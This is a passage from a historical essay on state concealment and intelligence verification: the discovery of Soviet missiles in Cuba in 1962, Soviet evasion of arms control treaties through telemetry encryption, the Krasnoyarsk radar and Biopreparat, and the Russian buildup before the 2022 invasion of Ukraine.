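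McCone was right about the missiles but partly wrong about the purpose of the SA-2s. Holland, citing General Gribkov, writes that the Soviets sent the SA-2s to defend the missiles against air attack, and that Khrushchev relied on camouflage to fool reconnaissance aircraft. Statsenko's account supports this. He complains, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive translation, that the Soviet air defences were ready by 1 October but did not have permission to switch on their surveillance radars until 26 October.

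The SA-2s on their own were also poor evidence that ballistic missiles would follow, because Moscow had already supplied them to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia without sending ballistic missiles afterwards. McCone's stronger argument was that Khrushchev badly needed missiles that could reach the United States. The estimators accepted this motive but thought the risk would deter him.

McCone's politics also made him less persuasive. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, and in August he had suggested faking an attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Officials who thought he wanted an excuse to invade Cuba discounted his warnings about missiles there.

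McCone's theory that the SA-2s were there to stop the U-2s from seeing what was on the ground suggested that the ballistic missiles would arrive only once the SA-2s were working. Lehman writes that senior officials always discussed the threat on that assumption. In mid-September they thought they still had several weeks, but the first R-12s were already ashore. McCone himself did not want to wait, and on 7 September he had urged frequent repeat flights.

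### The estimate of 19 September

The intelligence agencies gave their formal answer, without dissent, in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), usually called SNIE 85-3-62.

The agencies argued that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. An offensive base might provoke the invasion Moscow wanted to prevent. The agencies recognized that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would supplement Khrushchev's small force of intercontinental ones, and that he might see a large political gain in defying the United States if he could get away with it. But they believed the Soviet Union had never put such missiles even in its Eastern European satellites, and they thought Moscow would almost certainly expect a dangerous American reaction. They considered a submarine base more likely than missiles,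 but thought that neither fit Soviet policy.

The argument has a gap, because in the passages that Lehman quotes, the agencies worked out how dangerous an offensive base would be for Moscow but did not ask how much of that danger a successful deception would remove. How risky the deployment looked to Khrushchev depended on when he expected the Americans to find out. They could bomb the missiles if they discovered them before they were ready to fire, but he thought Kennedy would have to accept them if he revealed them himself in November, when they were ready.

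Lehman makes a different criticism, that the estimators were still thinking of the slow arms programmes Moscow had run for Egypt and Iraq, although the Cuban one was plainly much faster and Soviet crews were probably manning the new sites. They also had a recent example of Soviet boldness from that August, when Soviet crews took six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch over West New Guinea.

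Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimate, later defended it by saying that McCone would have lost the argument even if he had been in Washington. Holland quotes Kent's reasoning that McCone had only an "intuitive guess", while all the other intelligence chiefs and the president's four best experts on the Soviet Union (three former ambassadors and a serving one) were against him. This is probably true, but it shows that the mistake was widespread, not that it was reasonable. A better defence is that the agencies correctly predicted that missiles in Cuba would provoke a dangerous response from Washington, and Khrushchev had to take them home.

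Absher, an analyst in Kent's office, was less forgiving. He joined in June 1962 and helped draft every estimate on Cuba from then until the following February. In *Mind-Sets and Missiles*, Absher (2009) blames a "status quo mind-set", the habit of assuming that Moscow would not do what, as far as the agencies knew, it had never done before.

The timing was also unlucky. No eyewitness report of an R-12 had reached Washington by 19 September. The CIA circulated the first one two days later, but the agencies did not revise the estimate.

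### The photo gap

Until September the CIA normally flew two U-2 missions a month over Cuba, each crossing the island from west to east and back. Two incidents elsewhere made these flights politically awkward. On 30 August a U-2 strayed over Soviet territory at Sakhalin, and about nine days later another was lost over China. With SA-2s now in Cuba, a U-2 could easily be lost there too.

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, pressed for restrictions. On the morning of 10 September, Bundy gave the committee that planned U-2 missions half an hour to answer three questions. He asked how important it was to fly over Cuban soil, how much would be lost by photographing at an angle from offshore, and whether anyone involved in the planning might want to provoke an incident. He asked the last question because he and Rusk thought the CIA and the Pentagon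 had trapped the president at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and might try it again. That afternoon, Bundy withdrew approval for the one remaining September flight.

At a meeting later that day the CIA, represented in McCone's absence by his deputy, General Marshall Carter, asked for two long flights to cover the parts of the island that the last two missions had not photographed. Rusk objected that he was trying to negotiate over Berlin, and that losing an aircraft over Cuba would also endanger America's accepted right to fly offshore. Robert Kennedy accused Rusk of having no guts but eventually went along with him. They settled on four short flights, two over international waters and two crossing small parts of the island quickly. The president approved them the next day.

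According to Lehman, the CIA had to promise that its routes would avoid the SA-2s before its flights could be approved, though nobody wrote down a ban on flying near them. This arrangement later allowed Bundy to say, accurately, that the president had authorised every flight put to him.

The weather then made things much worse. Because approvals were hard to get, the CIA did not launch a mission if forecasters expected clouds over more than a quarter of the target. The four short flights needed four clear days, while two long ones would have needed only two. The programme took 26 days, from 12 September to 7 October, and the weather over the areas still to be photographed was bad on 20 of them. Kennedy also expected the CIA to finish the approved flights before it asked for more.

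The flights found more SA-2 sites but didn't find the ballistic missiles, because their routes avoided the places where the missiles were. Officials nevertheless cited the photographs to rebut critics who said Cuba was becoming an offensive base. Republicans later called the episode the "photo gap", mocking the missile gap that Democrats had campaigned on in 1960.

McCone returned to Washington on 23 September and only then learned how limited the flights had become. Early in October the head of the photographic centre showed him a map of the areas photographed since the start of September, and large parts of Cuba were blank. McCone took the map to the Special Group, the committee that oversaw covert operations against Cuba, on 4 October, and argued heatedly with Robert Kennedy about whether the flights had been restricted at all. The next day Bundy told McCone that he did not think the Soviets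 would go that far, and McCone thought Bundy seemed relaxed about how little anyone knew.

### From the sightings to a flight plan

By then a few reports from the ground had begun to stand out. In a secret-ink message dated 7 September, an agent wrote that "very secret and important work" was going on near San Cristóbal, about 60 miles west of Havana. He thought it involved missiles, and he supplied coordinates. A refugee described a convoy carrying long, canvas-covered objects in Havana on 12 September and, under questioning, said they resembled R-12s. Another refugee had seen a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September.

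CIA analysts noticed how well the two refugees' accounts matched and tentatively concluded that both men had seen the same convoy. Between 1 and 3 October they prepared a target card, a formal request for photographs, for an area between four towns around San Cristóbal. They specifically requested a search for R-12s. Lehman calls the refugees' accounts the first authentic reports of such equipment to reach Washington.

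The Soviet dates do not fully match this account. By Statsenko's count, the only R-12s in Cuba on 12 September were six that had landed on the south coast for a regiment in central Cuba. The first missiles for the west came ashore at Mariel on 16 September, which fits the second sighting very well. The first refugee may have seen something else, or he may have had his date wrong, which would also explain why the two convoys looked like one. The agent cannot have seen an R-12, since none had landed by 7 September, but he had probably noticed the preparations. According to Lehman, the evictions, the road repairs and the closing of the area all came before the missiles did, and the first thing the analysts put on the target card was that there was a restricted area. Guarding San Cristóbal to keep people out therefore helped to attract attention to it.

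Other true reports were less useful. On 20 September the CIA circulated an agent's report that somebody in Cuba, whose identity is still censored, had boasted on 9 September that the country had "many mobile ramps for intermediate range rockets". The report was too vague to locate them. Senator Kenneth Keating, a New York Republican, claimed on 10 October that there were six missile bases, but he refused to give McCone any details. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* argues that his obvious partisanship made Kennedy's cabinet more willing to dismiss the idea.

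The target card did not immediately lead to a flight. Most of the analysts were not cleared to know the U-2 routes, so they waited for photographs of western Cuba without realising that nobody had scheduled any. They also could not publish their suspicions, because senior intelligence officials had imposed a further ban on reports about offensive weapons to prevent a leak that would have limited the president's choices. Lehman thinks that without this ban Kennedy might have heard about San Cristóbal just over a week earlier. A later CIA review concluded that the ban also prolonged analysts' scepticism, since a printed report might have changed some minds.

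Officers in the CIA's Cuba task force also worried that the White House would see another request for a flight as a CIA plot, so they showed their map to a DIA colonel and asked him to send the request through the Pentagon.

The Special Group met again on 9 October. A CIA air officer put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. McCone had wanted wide coverage but, as *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013) describes, got a single curtailed flight over western Cuba. The flight was meant to photograph the suspected R-12 site and to pass over one of the SA-2 sites closest to being operational to see whether the site reacted, so that planners could judge the danger of sending more aircraft.

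The SA-2s therefore influenced the route in September mostly because planners wanted to avoid them. Nobody had yet worked out what the sites were guarding. Lehman noticed only in retrospect that the two main groups of SA-2 sites surrounded the areas chosen for ballistic missiles.

McCone later insisted that suspected missiles were not the reason the flight went to San Cristóbal. The proposal put to the Special Group contradicts him, since its first item was a U-2 flight over the suspected site. He may have been thinking of his own argument that the CIA should be free to photograph all of Cuba whatever the refugees said. His pressure probably won permission to fly over western Cuba, and the sightings determined where in the west the aircraft went.

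### Identifying the R-12

Clouds delayed the mission again from 10 to 12 October. The White House also moved it from the CIA to the Air Force, because the cover story for a pilot who was shot down would be slightly more believable if he was in the military. Holland thinks training the new pilot on the CIA's more powerful U-2 delayed the mission, but Lehman saw no reason to believe the transfer caused any delay.

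According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972), Major Richard Heyser began his crossing at 7:37 a.m. on Sunday 14 October. He flew almost due north and took 928 photographs in six minutes. He was off the planned course, but luckily the two routes crossed over San Cristóbal.

The film reached the photographic centre on the morning of 15 October, and shortly before four that afternoon a team of four interpreters announced that there were medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba. They were this quick because they knew what an R-12 unit looked like. Absher credits satellite photographs of missiles inside the Soviet Union and the R-12's secret operating manual, which Penkovsky had photographed for the CIA and the British. Yesin credited earlier U-2 pictures of R-12 units in the Soviet Union, which may also have helped. An R-12 site also had many recognisable features, and Hansen lists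 fuel trucks, tanks, several buildings and hundreds of metres of thick cable around each launcher's concrete slab.

Analysts had lacked such references the previous month, when they tried to identify a missile site at Banes, on the north-eastern coast. The flight of 29 August had photographed the site, and nobody had seen anything like it in pictures of the Soviet Union. By about 6 September, analysts suspected that its missiles were meant for surface targets, but it took another set of photographs, and until 14 September, to establish that it was a short-range coastal defence site.

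CIA officials telephoned Bundy at about ten that evening, and the president learned of the missiles the next morning, 16 October. He immediately lifted all the restrictions on U-2 flights.

Absher adds that the manual helped analysts calculate when each site would be ready, and their estimates were close. On 20 October the CIA judged that the San Cristóbal site, which it considered the most advanced, could now be fully operational. According to Statsenko, the first of his regiments in that area was ready on 25 October. The regiment that was ready on 20 October was near Sagua la Grande, at the other end of his deployment.

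### What the Americans never found

The U-2s flew constantly from then on, and low-level jets joined them on 23 October, but some of the most dangerous parts of the deployment stayed hidden.

Soviet troops were the largest of these. In mid-September the CIA expected new arrivals to bring the number of "technicians" to about 4,200. Its later figure was only about a quarter of the roughly 41,900 men in Cuba by late October.

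The Americans also did not know about the nuclear warheads for short-range battlefield weapons. Hansen cites 99 nuclear charges on the *Indigirka*, which docked on 4 October, and says these were about two-thirds of all those sent to Cuba. That would make about 150 in total, while Statsenko counted only 36 for his R-12s. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* mentions FROG rockets, which could have destroyed an American invasion force. Absher believes an invasion was only 48 to 72 hours away when Khrushchev backed down on 28 October. The first troops ashore would have met several times as many Soviet soldiers as they expected, armed with nuclear weapons their commanders had not planned for.

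Kennedy repeatedly asked where the R-12 warheads were, because the missiles were of little use without them. The CIA never found out for certain. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the photo-interpreters wrongly decided that the warheads were probably in a guarded facility near Mariel. Statsenko writes that his men kept them in a central depot, at least 110 kilometres from the nearest R-12 regiment. On the night of 26 October, at the height of American surveillance, his men drove some of the warheads 500 kilometres to the regiment near Sagua la Grande.

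Warheads and troops were easier to hide than missiles because they did not need concrete pads or a distinctive arrangement of vehicles. From the air, a van carrying a warhead looked like any other van. The U-2s were very good at finding things with a large and familiar signature, and the Soviets failed to hide the R-12 sites but succeeded in hiding the warheads and troops.

### Statsenko's count of overflights

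Statsenko reports 60 American flights over Cuba in August, of which Cuban radar detected ten, and 23 in September, of which it detected seven. His total of 71 for the whole period up to 22 October is probably a mistake, because August and September alone add up to 83. He also says the Cubans detected about 20 per cent of the flights, which fits the monthly figures (17 out of 83) better than the total (17 out of 71 would be 24 per cent).

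The American record is far smaller. Lehman and Holland together list nine U-2 missions from the start of August to 14 October, not counting one that turned back. Only two were in August, and two of the nine stayed outside Cuban airspace.

Statsenko may also have been counting other aircraft. The US Navy was photographing Soviet ships around Cuba, and he complains about foreign aircraft that strayed out of the international air corridors. It is also unclear how he could count flights that the radar had missed, since he writes only that the Soviets established this later.

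His figures are unreliable as a record of American flights, but they show that this Soviet commander thought the Americans had photographed the whole island systematically since 1 August. Soviet officers who overestimated the surveillance this badly could not have deliberately exploited the photo gap, and there is no sign that they knew about it.

### What caused the delay

The first R-12 equipment reached the San Cristóbal area on about 17 September, so no photograph could have shown it there before then. Heyser's flight came 27 days later.

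Bad weather probably accounts for the first nine of these days. Lehman's weather record covers only the places the CIA had permission to photograph, so the west may sometimes have been clearer, but no U-2 brought back useful pictures from anywhere in Cuba until 26 September. From then until 7 October the sky was clear enough on four days, and each time the aircraft flew elsewhere. Weather again accounts for most of the last four days, from 10 to 13 October.

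Without the restrictions, the CIA might have found the missiles nine to 18 days sooner, depending on what one assumes about the flights and the weather. Under the old routine, the next U-2 would have crossed the whole island on the first clear day. If that was 26 September, it would have passed over the missile areas 18 days before Heyser did. But on 10 September the CIA had asked for two long flights over the parts of Cuba it had not yet seen, which did not include San Cristóbal. If it had finished those flights by about 29 September, it might have returned to the west on the next clear day, perhaps 5 October, nine days before Heyser's flight.

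Holland considers the photo gap more serious than the mistaken estimate, because what analysts believed should not have mattered as long as somebody went and looked. But the two are difficult to separate. Bundy and Rusk could accept a month without pictures of western Cuba because they did not expect to find anything there, and the CIA was in no hurry to go back, for much the same reason. This belief did a great deal of harm, but it was older and more widespread than the estimate of 19 September. Lehman found no case of anyone citing the estimate against a flight, so the document itself probably did little harm.

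Soviet deception mattered most before 17 September, when it allowed the missiles to be shipped across the Atlantic and unloaded without anyone identifying them. Over the following month it could not have hidden the sites from a single U-2 on a clear day, and its effect was mainly indirect. Night convoys and closed areas reduced the number of good sightings, and the false assurances agreed with what most officials already thought. Moscow was also hinting at a confrontation over Berlin after the American elections in November, and Rusk's worries about Berlin were one reason he wanted fewer flights. Lehman describes these hints as a diplomatic smokescreen, but Berlin was a real dispute, and Moscow may not have made them to cover the Cuban operation.

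In its official post-mortem of February 1963, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, under James Killian, called the deployment a "near-total intelligence surprise". It criticised the intelligence agencies for giving too little early warning, for failing to show senior officials the accumulated evidence, and for never revising the September estimate. These complaints are fair, particularly the last. But some of the evidence failed to reach senior officials because the agencies' chiefs had banned its publication to protect the president's freedom of action.

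Hansen notes that Killian's ten pages never mention deception, and he thinks analysts trained to look for it would probably have uncovered the missiles long before Heyser's flight. That overstates how much sooner they could have done so, because there was nothing to photograph at San Cristóbal until four weeks before the flight. Such analysts might still have asked what the false shipping papers and closed ports were for, and pressed for photographs sooner. McCone did more or less that without any training, but nobody listened to him.

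Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, is harsher. She grants that the agencies found the missiles days before they were operational, but says that until then they had utterly failed to anticipate them. She is right about the forecasting, but the collectors and working analysts did better than she allows. They picked San Cristóbal out of hundreds of bad reports within about two weeks of the first missiles arriving there.

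Raymond Garthoff argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's choices. Holland replies that the effect of a slightly later discovery matters more. The first regiment was ready on 20 October, six days after the flight, although its warheads were still 480 kilometres away and it would have needed about 24 hours to fire. If cloud had delayed the flight by another week, Kennedy would have had to decide whether to bomb missiles that might already have been able to launch in retaliation.

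## Soviet concealment under arms control treaties, 1972–1992

In 1972, ten years after American aircraft photographed its missiles in Cuba, the Soviet Union promised in writing not to interfere with American reconnaissance. No agreement had required it to allow the flights over Cuba. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, when Corona imagery began to disprove the supposed missile gap. Both governments wanted limits on their missiles, but Moscow would not accept foreign inspectors, so they relied on "national technical means", a state's own remote monitoring systems, chiefly satellites.

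### The rules of 1972

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, restricted defences against ballistic missiles. Under Article XII, each side checked the other's compliance by national technical means and agreed not to interfere with the other side's, for example by blinding a satellite. The article also banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The Interim Agreement of the same year, reprinted by the National Academies, limited offensive missiles and repeated both prohibitions in Article V.

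The ban on concealment was fairly narrow. It covered only concealment that interfered with verifying a treaty limit, so the Soviet army could go on hiding its tanks. Neither side had to change its existing construction or assembly practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The ban also did not cover lies, such as a false account of the purpose of something built in full view. Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body set up under Article XIII, but each side gave it information only voluntarily.

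The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, repeated these rules in Article XV and also tried to make weapons easier to recognise. It banned shelters over missile silos that impeded verification. Satellite images do not show how many warheads a missile carries, so if either side had tested a type of launcher with multiple-warhead missiles, the treaty counted every launcher of that type as having them. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 Bisons it used as tankers, so that satellite images would show they were not bombers. The Bison was one of the bombers whose flights over Moscow had misled American observers in 1955. The United States never ratified SALT II, although both governments said they would abide by it.

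### Encrypted missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios data about its performance, called telemetry, to the ground. Each side listened to the other's. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) puts the usual number of channels at 40 to 60 and describes telemetry as one of Washington's few sources of technical detail about Soviet weapons. In the mid-1970s the Soviets began to encrypt some of the channels. Unlike good camouflage, encryption is obvious to observers, though they can't tell what it hides.

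American negotiators were slow to tackle the problem because they did not want to reveal how well the United States could listen. For several years they pressed for a ban on "deliberate concealment" while their instructions forbade them to mention telemetry. A Soviet negotiator eventually used the word "telemetry" himself.

By December 1978 the two sides were arguing about the wording of a rule on telemetry. Cyrus Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that Gromyko would accept a ban on withholding telemetry when this impeded verification. But Gromyko had not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification, which would mean that encoding it could never break the rule. The next day Vance told him that the Soviet practice of 29 July would impede verification even under Moscow's own wording. Vance could tell President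 Carter only that Gromyko "did not contradict" him. The Soviets encoded signals from another missile test that month, and Washington warned Moscow that doing so under the new treaty would be a violation, according to the press report *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*.

The final text allows each side to encrypt telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". An American negotiator interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* called this a "Catch 22". The Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include what the Americans wanted in those provisions.

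The rule mattered most for new missiles. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new, rather than as a modernised version of an existing one, if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them) differed from the existing missile's by more than 5 per cent. Photographs do not show throw-weight, and an observer whose estimates might be 10 per cent out could not check compliance with that limit.

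The Soviets had already declared the SS-24 as their new type when they began testing the SS-25 in 1983. They called the SS-25 a modernised SS-13, a 1960s missile. Washington calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. Moscow would not release the specifications, and American officials said that it encrypted the SS-25's telemetry more heavily than any other missile's.

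Gertz (1985), in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*, uses a leaked secret report to describe this argument in the Geneva commission. The Soviets asked the Americans to specify what information they could not pick up. The Americans refused because the answer would have shown Moscow the limits of their equipment. The question was clever because the rule banned encryption only if it hindered monitoring, and the Americans could not prove that it did without showing the Soviets how to hinder monitoring further.

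Moscow always maintained that it stayed within the rule. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, thought the Soviets had increased encryption around 1981 because Washington had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. A Soviet official in Geneva similarly said that neither side had strict obligations under an unratified agreement. The lack of ratification is a reasonable excuse for breaking the rule, but it does little to support Moscow's claim that it complied. President Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive 260* (1987), which the State Department has since published, calls the encryption "almost total". If so, it very likely impeded verification.

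### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-storey radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. American analysts concluded that the Soviets had been building it for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. In Cuba, by contrast, a U-2 had photographed the R-12 sites near San Cristóbal within a month of the first equipment arriving. Satellites had made reconnaissance routine, but they did not always detect new sites quickly. Perhaps nobody was looking for a radar of this kind so far inland.

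The ABM Treaty restricted such radars because they take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. A country that already had them could add the interceptors fairly quickly. Article VI(b) therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", where they could detect incoming missiles but were badly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

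Moscow said that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which was a good cover story because the treaty exempts radars used for that purpose. Agreed Statement F, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, limits phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, if their average power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square metres exceeds three million. But it allows a radar of any size, anywhere and facing any direction, if its purpose is to track objects in space or to verify treaties. The radar's legality therefore depended on what the Soviets meant to do with it.

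The Americans based their argument on the radar's location and orientation. It stood about 600 miles inside the nearest border, according to the press report *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, and its antenna faced north-east across almost 3,000 miles of Soviet territory. American analysts mapped the coverage of the other Soviet early-warning radars and found one gap, which the new radar filled. A State Department official added that it was not the kind of radar the Soviets used for space tracking and was in the wrong place for it. Reagan's 1987 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* also cited three similar radars that the Soviets had just started building. Their locations and orientation met the rule for early-warning radars, which made it harder to believe that the similar radar in Siberia was for tracking satellites.

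The Reagan administration became more confident over time that the radar violated the treaty. Reagan's January 1984 report, in the Reagan Library, said that it "almost certainly" did, and his February 1985 report dropped the qualification. Many people outside the government were unconvinced. A Los Angeles Times opinion piece of June 1986 claimed that most arms control experts disputed the administration's charges about the radar, the SS-25 and encryption, and that many thought them spurious. Some of the doubt came from distrust of Reagan, whose critics suspected him of looking for a reason to abandon arms control.

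Soviet officials already knew that the Americans were right. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note of 24 December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced inwards to cover missiles coming from the north-east. In the note, which the National Security Archive has published, he added that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that the Americans disputed this.

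Moscow gave up the story slowly. In September 1987 it let American visitors tour the site, and the next month it stopped construction. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would promise to keep the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. He still claimed that the radar was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later proposed turning it into an international space research centre. In October 1989 he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation of ABM". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quotes him as saying that Soviet policy was now "not to conceal, (but) to acknowledge and to correct mistakes".

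The American reading of the radar was therefore correct, and it rested largely on geometry that anyone could check on a map. Katayev's explanation is consistent with an early-warning radar built in an illegal place. It does not support Washington's larger fear that Moscow might be preparing a missile defence of the whole country.

### Biopreparat

In the same month as Shevardnadze's speech, the director of a Soviet biological institute defected to Britain and described a much larger violation, which Shevardnadze continued to deny.

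The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. It permits small quantities of dangerous agents for protective and peaceful purposes, because vaccine research requires them.

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in 1973, the year after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, as a civilian cover for military work. Its laboratories had believable civilian tasks, which could deceive even senior staff at first. Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected, was offered his own biotechnology laboratory in 1974. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), he had an unlimited budget and could recruit 400 of the best scientists, supposedly so that Soviet microbiology could compete with the West's. Officially, the laboratory worked on vaccines and crop protection, and he learned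 its real purpose only after it was running. The planners of Anadyr also deceived their own people, but soldiers who had been issued skis learned the truth within a few weeks, while a scientist at Biopreparat could spend years on work that partly matched its official description.

Pasechnik's institute was one of four major research institutes in Biopreparat, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). A small directorate of the General Staff ran the military part of the programme. Estimates for the whole programme, including the military sites, go as high as 65,000 people at dozens of locations, but it is less clear how many of them worked for Biopreparat. Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist on the subject, calls the programme the largest and most sophisticated of its kind in the world.

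The West's best clue before 1989 came from an accident in 1979 that caused an anthrax epidemic in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, notes that a military biological weapons facility stood just upwind of the neighbourhood where people fell ill. This gave the West strong grounds to suspect one army site, but not a network of civilian institutes.

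American officials could accuse Moscow without a defector's testimony. Reagan's report of January 1984 had already found that the Soviet Union maintained an offensive biological programme, and his 1987 directive refers to continued activity at "suspect" facilities, so Washington had some idea where to look. Neither document explains how officials knew this. Satellites could have provided only limited evidence. They could show buildings, fences and traffic, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

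The 1984 finding also had a credibility problem because it combined the accusation about the biological programme with a charge that the Soviets had supplied toxins for attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. According to the 1987 directive, studies of continuing reports of such attacks had produced "no positive results". Outsiders had no good way to tell that the accusation about the biological programme was much sounder than the one about toxin attacks.

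Pasechnik gave the Americans and British information they had lacked about the system's scale, its purpose, and its work on genetically engineered pathogens. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. He had run one of the largest production plants, so he knew about manufacturing as well as research. No newspaper named Pasechnik until 1994.

The Soviet papers that Hoffman published show how officials reacted to the danger of exposure. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence minister Dmitri Yazov objected that there had been no accident, and that an exchange would contradict Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons. Karpov, who had defended the space-tracking story in 1988, withdrew the proposal the next day and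 called its wording unfortunate. Two party officials, including Katayev, who had been frank about the radar in private, complained that Karpov had had no right to disclose anything.

In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors confronted Moscow with what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev an account of the programme. Hoffman considers the account highly selective, which suggests that officials were misleading their own president. On 1 August Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons," less than ten months after his speech about acknowledging mistakes.

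### Finding a site and establishing its purpose

Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the Soviets were able to dispute its purpose for six years. The West suspected that the Soviets had a biological weapons programme and suspected some of Biopreparat's sites, but it could not learn the programme's extent or prove its purpose until insiders described it.

The radar was the easier case because its purpose affected its shape. An early-warning radar has to point at the missiles it is meant to detect, and a satellite can see which way it points. The cover story never explained that direction, which made no sense for tracking spacecraft. A laboratory's purpose depends on what its staff grow and why, and hardly affects the outside of the building. Biopreparat's cover story was also partly true, so there was much less for analysts to disprove. A data centre is probably more like the laboratory,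 since its outside reveals little about what it is computing.

### Data exchange and inspection

Later agreements tried to cover what satellites could not detect. The Stockholm accord on military exercises, in force from January 1987, included on-site inspection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed that December, required each side to declare its missiles and their locations and let the other side's inspectors check. START, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, did the same for long-range weapons.

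START also repaired the telemetry rule by requiring both sides to broadcast their test data and, with limited exceptions, banning encryption. The Americans no longer had to prove that encryption harmed them. Both sides also had to hand over recordings of the data. Another way to withhold data was to transmit it at lower power. *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990), from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites, warned during the negotiations that the Soviets must not reduce their transmitting power, because the agency's satellites might then be unable to verify the treaty.

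Declarations and inspections work well for missiles because inspectors can count them and an undeclared missile is a violation wherever it turns up. Laboratories are much harder to monitor. American and British experts visited Soviet biological sites in January 1991 after long negotiations, eight months after the ambassadors' protest, so the Soviets had ample time to remove evidence. Most of the equipment would have had an innocent use anyway, and a plant could serve the weapons program without containing any weapons at the time of a visit. Hoffman describes the factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, as ready to produce tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order.

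The experts left the visits more suspicious than they had arrived, but Soviet officials continued to stonewall. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, eventually acknowledged the programme. Moscow later went back on this. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Russia's official position that "no offensive BW program had existed in the Soviet Union".

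## Russian decoys against satellites and image-recognition software since 2022

For most of the Cold War, only governments had satellites sharp enough to count tanks, and they kept most of the pictures secret. By 2021 private companies such as the American firm Maxar were selling detailed images, and journalists used them to follow the Russian military buildup around Ukraine. Russia could not hide a force of that size, so it tried to mislead observers about its purpose.

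### The build-up before the invasion

The first wave of troops arrived in March 2021. According to Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, Western governments dismissed the threat because the troops lacked the supporting units an invasion needs and the Kremlin had not prepared Russian opinion for a war. They were right, but the exercise left equipment in place for a faster build-up later. The Kremlin also concluded from the exercise that it could bring up the missing units before Ukraine's partners could send help.

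In September 2021 Russia held a large exercise, Zapad-21, partly in Belarus. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how important units and their ammunition stayed there afterwards. Satellite images then showed supporting units arriving. American officials also worried about medical supplies, including blood, which an army has little reason to stockpile for an exercise. In December the Washington Post saw an American briefing that put the number of troops near the border at 70,000 and predicted it would rise to as many as 175,000.

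The pictures showed that Russia could invade but not whether it would. Washington also had secret sources on Russia's intentions. American officials claimed to have penetrated Russia's political and military leadership, and by October 2021 they thought a major attack was likely.

The American and British governments published much of what they knew, hoping to deter or delay Moscow and to discredit its pretexts in advance. This put their credibility at risk. Officials expected an attack on 20 January, and President Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. No attack came on either date, and critics used the repeated warnings to ridicule later ones, according to *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank.

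In mid-February 2022 the Russian defence ministry announced that troops were withdrawing and released footage of tanks at a railway station. Janes (2022), a defence intelligence company, found the footage inconclusive because some clips showed tanks driving onto wagons and others showed them returning to camp. It then compared satellite images with social media posts and found that Russian forces had left their equipment stores for positions much closer to the border. It published these findings on 16 February, eight days before the invasion. Moscow's false assurances about Cuba in 1962 had lasted six weeks.

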